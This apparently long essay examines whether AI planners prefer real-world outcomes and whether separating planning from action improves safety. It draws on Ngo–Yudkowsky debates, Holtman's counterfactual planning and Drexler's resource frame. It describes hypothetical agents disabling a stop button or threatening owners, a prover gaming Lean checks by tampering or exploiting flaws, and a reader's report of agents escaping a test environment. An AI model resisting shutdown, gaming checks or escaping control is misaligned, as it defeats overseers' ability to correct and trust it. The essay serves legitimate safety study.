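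The objective in every row is to win the game. A stronger search would improve the moves in the first two rows but would never produce blackmail.

The essay argues that most plans that would work for a hard task, such as curing cancer, involve gaining power, so even a system that only lists plans is dangerous. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, tested this argument by substituting nine tasks into it, from winning a chess game against a grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The wording fits all nine equally well, but the argument clearly fails for chess. Something about the harder tasks must therefore make the difference, and Ngo wanted to know what.

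One commenter suggested that a task is safer the easier it is and the more isolated it is from the real world. Another pointed out that programmers can describe the search space of chess completely, so they never have to give the program access to anything else. A third objected that even chess would be unsafe for an arbitrarily powerful optimizer, which might gather computing power, protect its servers from being switched off and drug the grandmaster. The objection applies only if the optimizer's model contains servers and drugs. Ngo replied that he was asking about the first AI able to do a given task, and that a system can perform very well without the extra agency that would let it do slightly better. Existing chess programs are evidence for his view, since they beat the best human players without representing anything about a player's life. They are weaker evidence about founding a company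 or curing a disease, because nobody can write down the complete rules of either.

### Proving theorems and doing science

Mathematics resembles chess in this respect but includes much harder problems. In September 2021, Ngo discussed whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without endangering anyone with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects it to be extremely difficult to make advanced AI safe. Ngo thought one could train a system only on theorems, perhaps with one part setting problems and another solving them. He thought the system might become far better than any human mathematician and still have no goals about real-world outcomes.

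Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not an agent was plausibly much easier to build than other powerful systems. Learned pattern recognition could suggest steps, and an outer search like AlphaZero's could supply the direction. But he thought people who don't know what proving theorems requires would underestimate how much it has in common with other tasks. Human mathematicians constantly pursue goals as they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and they do so with abilities that earlier humans used to make hand axes and deal with each other. He compared this to a system that has learned to drive red cars, which is very close to being able to drive blue ones even if it never has.

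Ngo then asked about scientific problems, and Yudkowsky replied that several things make them thornier. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. Science also involves hypotheses about the real world, so the real world becomes "a thing that the AI is modeling, at all". Many kinds of science also require experiments, and to design one, the system has to search for a setup whose consequences in the world would tell two hypotheses apart.

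The second of these differences raises the pointers problem. A formal prover's states are lists of statements it still has to prove, and the rules of inference determine how each step changes the list. Its symbols don't have to correspond to anything in its surroundings. A physicist's variable for the mass of a particle has to correspond to something in the world, and it can be wrong even if it fits all the data so far. Experiments add the incentive Hibbard described, to act in ways that produce accurate observations.

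Ngo answered that modeling the real world is a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations that hardly differ from mathematics to humans moving around in physical bodies. A file of results from the Large Hadron Collider gives a system a very different kind of experience from sound and video recorded by a body it controls. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said that an AI that worked only on observations it had not influenced would be more dangerous than one that did mathematics, but perhaps less dangerous than an active scientist. However, he doubted that the amount of influence mattered much compared with the abilities that any influence requires, since making a single mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would be about as hard as making millions.

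Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how easily a system might acquire a model of itself. Ngo thought this was very unlikely to happen by accident, unless training rewarded it. Yudkowsky distinguished whether a system needs a self-model to do science from whether training would bring it close enough to stumble into one, especially if self-modeling were slightly useful. Ngo's scale measures what a model covers now, which determines the plans a search can currently find, while Yudkowsky worried about what the same machinery could cover after a small change. A prover with no model of people could be harmless in use and still need only a small change to gain one.

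### What proved the Riemann hypothesis

The third task on Ngo's 2022 list was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how closely the count of prime numbers follows its expected value. He guessed that the essay's argument failed there too. One commenter agreed that a safe system could probably solve the problem, because it is hard but isolated from the world.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he says, making tens of contributions that left him in awe. His timeline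 runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

Unlike the mind Ngo described in 2021, which perhaps understands only mathematics, Claude is a general-purpose language model, and its model of the world includes mathematicians. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found another new result. Claude offered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. A planner whose states are lists of unproved statements could not make either suggestion.

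The proof therefore confirms that the task doesn't require a takeover, and Claude's part in Alpöge's account consists of mathematics. It is little evidence of whether a system with a purely mathematical model could have done the same. It also can't establish whether Claude has preferences about the world, because a system that had them might also prove a theorem on request. A person also provided some of the direction. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a mathematician's blog, credits Alpöge with unusual skill at getting new theorems out of AI and leaves open how much of this success is due to better models and more computing power. Ngo had hoped that the first AI able to do a difficult intellectual task would be much worse at acting in the world than at the task, but the first AI to do this one was a general system.

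Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, called the proof a warning sign. He expects its methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. This repeats his point about red and blue cars, that a problem's isolation limits what its solution can do but not the abilities a system acquires in learning to solve such problems. His forecast is more convincing for tasks with a clear test, such as making a program run faster, than for tasks like judging whether a plan has acceptable side effects.

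Mathematics is unusual in how completely people can test the result. Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, the proof-checking language, which no person could read through. Suppose that a prover gets credit whenever Lean accepts its output. This is an observation-based objective, and there are at least three ways to satisfy it without a proof. The prover could prove an easier statement under the same name, exploit a flaw in Lean's logic, or hide code in its output that interferes with the checking program. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes precautions against all three:

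- Volunteers put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, which relies only on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.
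- The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, which no malicious code in the original files could reach.

The first precaution deals with binding, the second with exploitation and the third with tampering. A prover whose model contains only rules of inference could not plan any tampering, because that model includes no computer, but a general language model could. The flood service has no such safeguards, because no library contains an agreed formal statement of what a dry town is, and no program can certify that a plan will keep a town dry.

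### Films, novels and other make-believe

A system with a broad model can also plan for worlds that don't exist, for example by working out how a detective in a novel might escape from a locked room. Hibbard similarly separates imagined worlds from the actual one when he remarks that films update only his model of make-believe worlds. He would still expect his street to be dry after watching a flood on screen.

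This works because he keeps track of where an observation comes from. He corrects his ordinary model using what he sees and acts on its predictions, but does neither with a make-believe model. A make-believe model can still closely resemble reality. A novelist who plots a bank robbery may use the exact floor plan and guard schedule of a real bank. The novelist makes the plan for the story and may be horrified by the thought of a real robbery, but the plan would work just as well in the real bank as in the book. Calling a planner's model fictional therefore gives no protection if its output goes to other people. In this respect, the novelist's plot is like any other plan handed to someone else.

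### Acting on plans from an edited world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes agents that learn an accurate model of their surroundings, plan in a deliberately altered version of it, and then carry out those plans in the real world.

Holtman describes each agent with two diagrams. The *learning world* contains the agent and its real environment, where the agent records which state followed each state and action. From this record a learning system produces a function L, which approximates the true probabilities of the next state. The *planning world* exists only in the agent's computer. It starts from the current state, uses L to predict what follows, and has a reward function R. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest value of

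E[ Σ gᵗ · Rₜ ],

where Rₜ is the reward at step t of the planning world and g is the discount factor. It then performs the first action of that policy in reality. In an ordinary agent, the planning world is as accurate a projection of the future as L allows. In a counterfactual planner, the designers make it wrong in some chosen respect.

One of these designs has a stop button. In the learning world, the agent has two modes, "go" and "stop". In "go" mode, it takes the action that is best in the planning world. When somebody presses the button, the agent switches to "stop" mode and does nothing from then on. The planning world has no such modes, so even if L correctly predicts that a person will press the button, the agent in the planning world carries on after the press.

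Suppose a machine makes 10 boxes of paperclips a day for 10 days, and its reward is the number of boxes, with no discounting. There is a 50% chance that its owners will press the button at the end of the fourth day. The machine could spend the first day disabling the button, but it would make no boxes that day.

| Plan | Score if the planning world includes the stop | Score if the button has no effect in the planning world |
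|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 | 100 |
| Disable the button first | 90 | 90 |

With an accurate planning world, the machine disables the button. With the edited one, it leaves the button alone, because the button does nothing in that world and disabling it would take a day and lose 10 boxes. The machine then makes 70 boxes on average in reality, although its planning world predicted 100. Model error is usually a defect in a planner, but the designers want it here because it keeps the button working, even though the machine makes 20 fewer boxes on average than if it had disabled the button.

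The edit also remains in place as the agent learns. The agent builds a new planning world at every step, so better data improve L without restoring the stop. The agent doesn't need to be ignorant of anything in its environment, because its only false assumption is about its own later actions. This is much like the grid world with rocks and diamonds, where the agent that planned as if it would never change had no reason to avoid the user's correction.

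Holtman's simplest edit makes the planning world end after a fixed number of steps, although the real agent keeps running. If the machine looked only four days ahead, it would leave the button alone even with the stop included, because disabling the button would score 30 and leaving it alone would score 40. Such an agent never sacrifices reward within its horizon for gains beyond it, which makes its actions easier for people to interpret and makes it a weaker opponent if people ever have to fight it.

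### How the stop button can still fail

The edit removes the direct reason to disable the button, but Holtman shows that an indirect one can remain. The people in the planning world behave as L predicts, so if L is accurate, they act like real people, who expect the button to work. Suppose the machine could threaten its owners into supplying material for 40 more boxes, but the threat works only if they can't reach the button. Blocking the button and then making the threat would score 90 + 40 = 130, which is more than 100. A more accurate model of people makes this plan easier to find. The plan stops scoring higher only if, in the planning world, the owners would always get to the button first.

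A further safeguard in Holtman's design stops the agent when the best score available in its planning world exceeds a limit, on the theory that an agent with such good prospects has become too powerful. With a limit of 120 boxes, the machine would stop before it took the first step toward the threat. But if the threat were worth only 15 extra boxes, the plan would score 105, enough to beat honest work and too little to trigger the limit. (A third safeguard stops the agent after a fixed time, in case nobody is left to press the button.)

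The machine also has no reason to protect the button. It might strip the button's cable because it needs the wire, or damage the control panel because L wrongly predicts that a heavy load will fit past it, or because it tries random actions to learn. Holtman concludes that no technique can provably reduce these risks to zero, and recommends several independent safeguards along with human oversight.

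Holtman argues that only the agent in the planning world has the reward function R, while the real machine runs a program that looks up what that agent would do. Some readers may suspect that a sufficiently intelligent machine would eventually recognize that the button stands in the way of R and want it gone, but Holtman replies that this confuses the two agents. One could also assign the real machine a reward function, such as one point for every action its program prescribes, but any behavior would be rational by that standard.

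The reply is right about the direct incentive. A stronger search finds better plans for the edited world, and in that world the button still does nothing. But R still has a lot of influence on the real factory. The planning world copies the factory in every respect except the stop, so the machine will pursue paperclips through everything else its model covers, including the people who might press the button.

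## Whether scoring predicted outcomes amounts to preferring them

Holtman gives the reward for paperclips to an agent in an imagined world and denies that the real machine has it. Most people who watched the machine fill boxes all day would simply say that it wants paperclips. The case for taking them literally is short:

1. A planner selects plans by the scores of their predicted outcomes.
2. The predictions represent actual outcomes.
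3. To select by represented outcomes is to prefer some of those outcomes to others.

So the planner prefers some states of the world to others. The flood service, for example, prefers a dry town to a flooded one.

The planner only compares numbers in its own model, but this does not show that it lacks preferences about the world. A human engineer choosing between two flood defenses also compares outcomes she imagines, because she cannot inspect the future. If that ruled out preferences about the world, nobody would have them. Anyone who denies that the planner has such preferences on these grounds needs to identify a difference between it and the engineer.

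### Plans chosen for more than their outcomes

Ngo suggested that a system's primary aim could be to produce plans with certain properties, not all of which need to be properties of the outcomes. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave the examples of deference to a human user and corrigibility (roughly, openness to correction). Ngo was correcting a summary of his views that Shah had written in November 2021.

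In the notation of the planning loop, such a planner could maximize

E_M[ U(outcome) | p ] + w · c(p),

where c(p) is 1 if plan p has the desired property and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of that property. Suppose that opening the relief gate keeps the town dry with probability 0.9. A complicated pumping schedule would do so with probability 0.95, but nobody on the council can follow it. If a plan that the council can check earns a bonus of 0.08, the gate scores 0.98 and the schedule 0.95. The service then recommends the gate, although it predicts a slightly worse outcome.

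This service does not select by outcomes alone, but it still prefers a dry town when other things are equal. It would choose the better of two checkable plans, and it would recommend the pumping schedule if that plan's probability rose to 0.99. To remove the preference completely, the designers would have to make the service ignore outcomes, and it would then be no use against floods. In a September 2021 discussion of this limit with Ngo, Yudkowsky compared a planning system that does not aim at consequences to "nonwet water", because a plan is a path to some outcome.

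Any feature of a plan can be described as a feature of the resulting world. One could therefore also defend the first step of the argument by counting the property as part of the outcome, so that the service prefers a world in which the council carries out a plan it could check. The claim would then hold for every possible planner and so be uninformative about any of them.

Ngo had also proposed that obedience might be as natural a goal for a mind as making paperclips. Yudkowsky answered with a comparison to bureaucracy. He argued that even a simple goal requires complicated behavior in a complicated world, so a rule book that produced the same behavior without mentioning the goal would need a vast number of instructions of the form "if you observe this, do that". Ngo accepted the point about complexity. Jaan Tallinn, who was following the discussion, added that people still have a good reason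 to want rule-following agents, which are easier to predict, and that people willingly accept less competence in return.

Yudkowsky's reply is strong against a planner that follows only rules, but weaker against one that scores outcomes and also gives weight to other things. In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky accepts that such planners are possible but expects the added constraints to make them plan less well, so engineers will probably build something else first. Ngo's suggestion is coherent even if that forecast is right.

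### What makes a prediction about the town

Anyone who claims that predictions represent actual outcomes must explain what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Its label can't be the explanation, since an engineer could type "town dry" beside any variable in the model.

Causal accounts start from the idea that a state represents whatever reliably causes it, much as tree rings indicate a tree's age. This idea makes mistakes hard to explain. In the faulty flood model, both a dry town and a stuck gauge turn on the variable "town dry". If the variable represents whatever turns it on, it represents "dry town or stuck gauge" and is never wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

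Fodor proposed in 1987 to identify errors by asking which causal links depend on which. A horse on a dark night may make someone think "cow", but only because cows cause that thought. If cows stopped causing it, horses would stop too, but cows would still cause it if horses stopped, so the thought is about cows.

In the flood service, the town and the wedge both affect the variable only through the gauge reading. The town's effect on the variable depends on the reading's effect, but the reading would still affect the variable if the town no longer affected the gauge. By Fodor's test, the variable is about the reading. That seems right for the faulty model, but the test may also give this answer for any planner that relies on a single sensor. Adding a street camera would help because the town could then affect the variable through either the gauge or the camera, and would be the common cause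 behind both.

Planning adds another problem for causal accounts. The predicted flood has not happened yet, and never will if the service rejects the plan that would lead to it, so it can't cause anything. A defender of the causal account has to say that the variable gets its meaning when the service observes real floods and keeps that meaning when the planner uses the variable to predict.

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan argued that what a state represents depends on its function, which depends on its history. The state represents what had to be true for the parts that use it to succeed in the way that led to their preservation. A frog snaps at any small dark moving object, including a lead pellet, but its ancestors survived because enough of those objects were edible. On this account, the signal in the frog's brain represents food, and a frog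 that swallows a pellet has made a mistake.

Training can play the part of natural selection here, because it keeps the changes to a network that improve the network's results. What a variable represents then depends on what the training rewarded:

| How engineers trained the model | What "town dry" represents on Millikan's account |
|---|---|
| They compared its predictions with gauge readings | The reading |
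| They compared its predictions with street inspections, including cases where the gauge was wrong | The streets |
| They compared its predictions with street inspections, but only in cases where the gauge was right | Disputed |

In the last row, the streets and the reading agreed every time the variable proved useful. Critics raise the same objection about the frog, since food and small dark objects usually went together. Millikan can answer that the frog's ancestors survived because what they ate was nutritious, not because it was dark. The corresponding answer for the service is that the labels came from inspectors who looked at the streets, but the training would have kept a variable that tracked the gauge just as readily. The history supports the view that the variable represents the streets only if it includes what the engineers were trying to do.

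Neither account guarantees that a trained planner's predictions concern what its users care about. MuZero, for instance, is trained to predict rewards, values and moves. By Millikan's standard, its latent states may represent how promising a position is without representing where the pieces are.

A prediction's accuracy is separate from what it is about. The prediction that breaching the levee would save the town was badly wrong, but it could be wrong only because it was about the town. The simulation lemma limits how much such errors can worsen the chosen plan, but only once someone has specified what the predictions are about.

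### Three accounts of preference

If the service selects by outcomes and its predictions represent the town, whether it prefers a dry town depends on what a preference is.

On one account, a preference is whatever combines with beliefs to determine a choice. The service's utility function fits this account because it combines with the model's predictions to determine which plan the service recommends. A change to either the model or the utility function may change the recommended plan, even if the other stays the same. The service therefore has a preference almost by construction, at least while it is running.

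Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the SmartVault example, points out that scoring predicted outcomes may involve little preference for them. A system that can work out which action would lead to the most X may just as readily work out which would lead to the most Y. If someone asks it how to keep the town dry and then how to flood it, it will give a good plan each time, so the preference comes more from the question than from the system. Drexler similarly describes planning models that "respond to goals as prompts" and so have no reason to defend one goal against the next.

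The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in *Inquiry* (1984) that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The condition about beliefs allows the definition to cover people whose beliefs are false, such as a traveler with a wrong map.

This account gives less support for saying that the flood service prefers a dry town. The council often ignores advice to open the gate but always agrees to sandbags, so recommending sandbags protects the town better. A service that scores each plan as if people will follow it still recommends the gate, even if it could predict the council's reaction. It is disposed to find a plan that would work if followed, which is not quite the same as being disposed to keep the town dry.

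Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, relies on a similar idea in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023). He defines wanting "in the behaviorist sense" as steering back toward a target whenever something gets in the way. He argues that a system needs this ability to succeed at long and difficult projects, so a system that becomes good at them will also start to behave as if it wants things. Soares treats this as a matter of degree.

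His reason is that the world is too unpredictable for a complete plan. For a research program of 30 experiments, each with two possible results, a plan that covered every sequence of results would have 2³⁰, or about a billion, branches. So the plan has to include someone or something that can think again after each result. As in the chess example, an oracle could recommend a first step and ask its users to report the result.

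Christiano does not see why this changes anything, since users can ask the same question many times as easily as once, and can also change the question. If "wanting" just means that the system proposes good strategies when asked, the user controls what it wants, whereas the usual arguments about AI risk assume that nobody controls this. One commenter added that a person can work out a plan for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it, because their only goal would be to answer the question. A reader who defended Soares replied that the person probably answers to serve other goals. Similarly, a system that could answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, and answering questions is unlikely to be the main one.

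Another reader suggested asking where to draw the boundary of the system. A language model that answers one question at a time may show no persistent wanting, but a program that keeps asking it for the next step and carries out the answers may show a good deal. The flood service together with a council that reports back every morning will steer toward a dry town, and the persistence comes from the council. If a short program replaces the council, the same planner becomes part of a system that pursues the goal without help. Soares's view is therefore well supported for the combined system, while Christiano's objection holds for the planner inside it.

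Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts its behavior. People play against a chess computer by assuming that it will try to win, and the assumption works even if they know nothing about its program. Dennett also applied the idea to thermostats, although almost all of a thermostat's behavior can be predicted without it.

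By this standard, the service prefers a dry town if we can predict its recommendations by assuming that it does. When the only options are opening the gate and doing nothing, we can predict its recommendations equally well by assuming that it prefers a "dry" gauge reading. When wedging the gauge is also an option, the two assumptions predict different recommendations, and the better assumption is whichever one matches what the service recommends.

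The same standard appears in current arguments about AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defends talk of AI systems' drives and motivations as "useful and predictive". Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* recommends such language for predicting what AI agents do but warns against treating them as human in every respect.

The three accounts agree most closely while a planner is running. They give thinner and more varied answers about one that runs once, prints a plan and stops:

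| What a preference is | While the planner runs | After it has stopped | If the council puts the plan in a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state that determines choices together with beliefs | It prefers a dry town | A stored utility function remains, but it determines nothing | This has no bearing on the choice the planner made |
| A disposition to bring the outcome about | It is disposed to find a plan that would work | It has no active disposition, though somebody could run it again | It does nothing, unlike a person who wanted the town dry |
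| An interpretation that predicts behavior | It prefers a dry town, if this predicts the plan it picks | There is no behavior left to predict | An observer who expected a protest would be wrong |

The one-time planner can therefore have a preference in the weakest sense but lack most of what people expect of someone who wants something. It will not remind the council about the plan, and it will not object to a new goal or to being switched off.

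### Wanting an outcome and wanting to believe in it

An internal score could also express a preference about the planner's own beliefs. Robert Nozick's experience machine provides a way to distinguish this from a preference about the actual world. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines a machine that stimulates a person's brain so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while they float in a tank. People can choose their experiences in advance, and once inside they won't know they are in the tank. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do certain things and not just experience doing them.

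The person makes this decision before entering the machine, using their current beliefs. They predict that they would later believe they had written a novel, and that this belief would be false. If they wanted only the belief, a false one would be as good as a true one.

A planner can face the same choice. Earlier, the flood service could open the relief gate or alter its own model so that "town dry" always came out true. Suppose that it has an accurate model and a third option, which is to open a second gate as well. This protects the town better but destroys the building that houses the service's computer:

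| Plan | Chance that the town stays dry | Chance that the service will later register a dry town |
|---|---|---|
| Open the relief gate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alter the model | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Open both gates and lose the computer | 0.95 | 0 |

A service that wants the town to be dry opens both gates, although it will never learn the result. One that wants to register a dry town alters its model. Both calculate their scores inside the computer with the same accurate model, so where the calculation happens doesn't determine which preference a service has. That depends on whether it scores the predicted state of the town or its own predicted state.

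People's reactions to Nozick's example are less uniform than he expected. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a study that asked students to imagine they were already in such a machine. Many chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore be attachment to one's present life, whether real or simulated. This weakens Nozick's claim about what people value, but the distinction still holds, because a person who would plug in is still choosing between two different things.

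Refusing the machine also doesn't prove that a planner's preference is about the right part of the world. A service that wants the gauge to read "dry" would refuse to have its model altered, since that wouldn't change the gauge, and would wedge the gauge instead. The test rules out a preference about the service's own beliefs but doesn't solve the problem of binding.

### Drexler on whether AI systems want anything

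Drexler (2025) returned to these questions in a November essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, which he substantially revised and renamed *The Resource Frame* in January 2026. The essay starts from the observation that every intelligence people have known so far came from biological evolution. It contrasts a "creature frame", in which a capable AI is an agent with aims of its own, with a "resource frame", in which intelligence is a pool of abilities that people can direct.

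Drexler's main argument compares selection in evolution with selection in machine learning. Evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that doesn't preserve itself leaves no descendants, so all animal abilities developed alongside a drive to survive. Machine learning selects parameters, designs and training methods by how well they perform tasks. A system can be copied, stopped or updated from outside, and its survival is not part of the training objective. Drexler concludes that the default result is "responsive agency", in which systems apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role.

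According to a well-known argument, almost any final goal gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. Drexler accepts the argument but stresses that it applies only if the system acts on a final goal rather than merely reasoning about one. A planner may reason that a company with more money could cure more diseases, yet have no use for money of its own.

The revised essay is more qualified than its first title suggests, acknowledging that AI systems can behave in goal-directed ways and already do. Language models learn from text by people who want to live and have power, and can reproduce those patterns. Some training methods and designs could also give a system lasting goals. Drexler thinks these risks depend on particular choices that engineers can change. He also worries about systems that people select for being pleasing, as they selected dogs. Social media algorithms,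 for example, have done harm by succeeding at the measures people chose for them.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are lasting drives that belong to a self, from the narrow targets of digital systems. He uses deception as an example. A moth with misleading wing patterns knows nothing about them, but its genes have a stake in the deception because it affects how many copies of them survive. A language model in use has no such stake, so in Boudry's view it only appears to deceive. A reader objected that agents running on OpenAI models had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that this required neither malice nor a sense of self.

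Boudry's standard is stricter than any of the three accounts of preference. It is also stricter than Millikan's account of representation, which depends on past selection and not on what is at stake now. On Millikan's account, a laboratory frog that will never breed still has a signal that represents food. Similarly, training may have shaped a finished network's variables and ways of choosing, even if nothing about the network's future depends on its choices.

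Drexler and Boudry give good reasons to doubt that intelligence alone will make a planner want to survive. Those reasons do not count against attributing a modest preference to a planner that ranks a dry town above a flooded one. A planner without drives can still recommend a disastrous plan.

### Plans that other people carry out

Drexler's essay describes plans as "information artifacts, not commitments". In the organizations it recommends, AI systems draft and assess alternative plans, people choose among them, and other systems carry out limited tasks and report the results. The dispute over such arrangements is about how much separating planning from action improves safety.

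One position is that a planner optimizes only its model, not the world. On this view, a powerful search changes the world as intended only if the model corresponds closely to reality, and a planner might keep ranking plans by the model even if it knew the model was wrong. This correctly describes how the planner ranks plans. But people, companies and scientists also have poor models, and they still get a lot done by trying something, observing the result and trying again. A company can reduce its taxes year after year without a perfect model of tax law. A council that reports results back to its planner lets the planner improve its plans in the same way.

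Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a system that makes better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky questioned why this would make the system safer. If a machine designs a dangerous molecule, it makes little difference whether the machine sends the design to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with an imaginary time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no model, beliefs or wishes, but it will emit the outputs that lead to the most paperclips even if they also kill its operators. He concluded that "the danger is in the territory itself", because a plan's effects are facts about the world, not about the mind that produced it.

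If this is right, whether the planner has preferences matters much less for safety than the three-step argument might suggest. On the first account, the time machine has no preferences, because no state inside it combines with beliefs, yet its plans are as dangerous as plans can be. The time machine also makes no mistakes, whereas Yudkowsky notes that a superintelligent AI would be weaker because it could not predict a truly random lottery. A real planner ranks plans using its model, and the plans then affect the world. The two positions describe different stages of this process. The first position gives no reassurance when the model is accurate, and an inaccurate model may lead to plans that fail or cause harm nobody predicted.

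Ngo tried to draw the distinction differently by imagining a planner that receives a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a plan that would achieve the goal in that situation, even if the situation is hypothetical. It reasons about consequences but does not choose its own outputs in order to achieve something. Yudkowsky agreed that this was coherent and might be somewhat safer, but he doubted that training would produce a system that cared only about hypothetical situations. He also pointed out that users could get plans for the actual world just by entering it as the hypothetical situation, so the harmless system is "one line of outer shell command" away from a dangerous one.

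Ngo then asked about planners that are only moderately better than people. He suggested that training might make them spend 99% of their effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan, and that short, general plans might leave less room for manipulation. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs molecular machines and spends 1% of its thinking on killing its operators is lethal. He added that a plan short enough to be harmless, such as "go save the world", is useless because the difficult thinking still has to be done.

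Wentworth places the difficulty in the search for a plan rather than in whatever decides or acts. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with him, describes a researcher who asks an oracle for 100 plans to cure cancer and expects about half of them to be reasonable. Wentworth thinks nearly all possible plans fail, and most of those that work involve gaining power in ways that harm people. Human values are complicated, so only a tiny fraction of the working plans would be compatible with them.

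Reading the plans and rejecting the bad ones helps, but the result depends mostly on the process that produces the plans. Suppose that one working plan in a million is acceptable, and that the oracle returns working plans at random. The chance that 100 plans include an acceptable one is about 0.01%. If the researcher also mistakenly approves 1% of the bad plans, the approved plans will include about 10,000 bad ones for every good one.

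The weak point of the argument is its assumption that planners choose at random among the plans that would work, which real planners do not do. A system that has learned from what people have written or done will propose plans that resemble theirs, and most people's plans for medical research do not involve seizing power. The argument is stronger for tasks that no familiar plan can accomplish, because the system then has to consider plans less like its examples.

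Ngo replied that the argument proves too much, since the same wording applies to chess, where the argument fails. He also asked why the line should fall at one level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level. One commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold but gave an example above it. A special-purpose program might build a billion-dollar company by trading stocks, but if the company has to sell a real product against strong competitors, the planner must be able to outwit people, and from there it is a small step to outwitting its owners.

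This makes the threshold depend on what the planner must understand to do a task, as well as on how hard the task is. It does not show that a planner able to think of betrayal will recommend it. Even a planner whose model includes people could be far better at science than at gaining power, as Ngo hopes.

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Shah accepts that planning toward consequences is dangerous and that separating plans from actions does not solve the problem. But he argues that the separation raises the level of intelligence at which the problem leads to extinction. A plan handed to people can cause extinction only if it is complicated enough that they carry it out without realizing where it leads. A less capable planner might produce a terrible plan that everyone recognizes as terrible.

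Let h be the probability that a planner's recommendation is disastrous, and d the probability that people notice in time. If the planner acts on its own and nobody can intervene, the risk is h. If people have to carry out the plan, the risk falls to h(1 − d). For a proposal to wedge the town's only flood gauge, d is close to 1. For a pumping schedule with thousands of steps, d may be close to 0, in which case having people carry it out barely reduces the risk. Shah thinks it reasonably likely that safeguards like this one will hold until AI is capable enough to help prevent a catastrophe.

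Yudkowsky rejects this for any plan powerful enough to save the world. If people cannot understand such a plan, carrying it out themselves gives them little protection. If a plan's effects are small enough to be safe whatever it contains, he considers the planner no more useful than a rock. He suspects that optimists avoid choosing between power and safety by speaking abstractly, so that they can imagine a powerful system when asked whether it is useful and a weak one when asked whether it is safe.

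He therefore asked for examples, and Shah gave several. An AI assistant could examine another neural network and give its parts names that people understand. It could rewrite the network as a readable program, or search for inputs that make the network behave badly. Yudkowsky replied that better tools for inspecting a dangerous system might provide stronger evidence that it was planning to kill people, but not show anyone how to make it stop. Shah's last example goes a little further, since engineers could also train the network on the inputs the assistant finds.

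People can partly check each of these outputs by running the rewritten program or trying the troublesome input themselves. Shah's safeguard works best for results like these, which are hard to find but comparatively easy to test. Yudkowsky's example of a powerful plan contains megabytes of instructions for tiny machines that place trillions of atoms, and the people carrying it out could not tell from the instructions what they were about to build.
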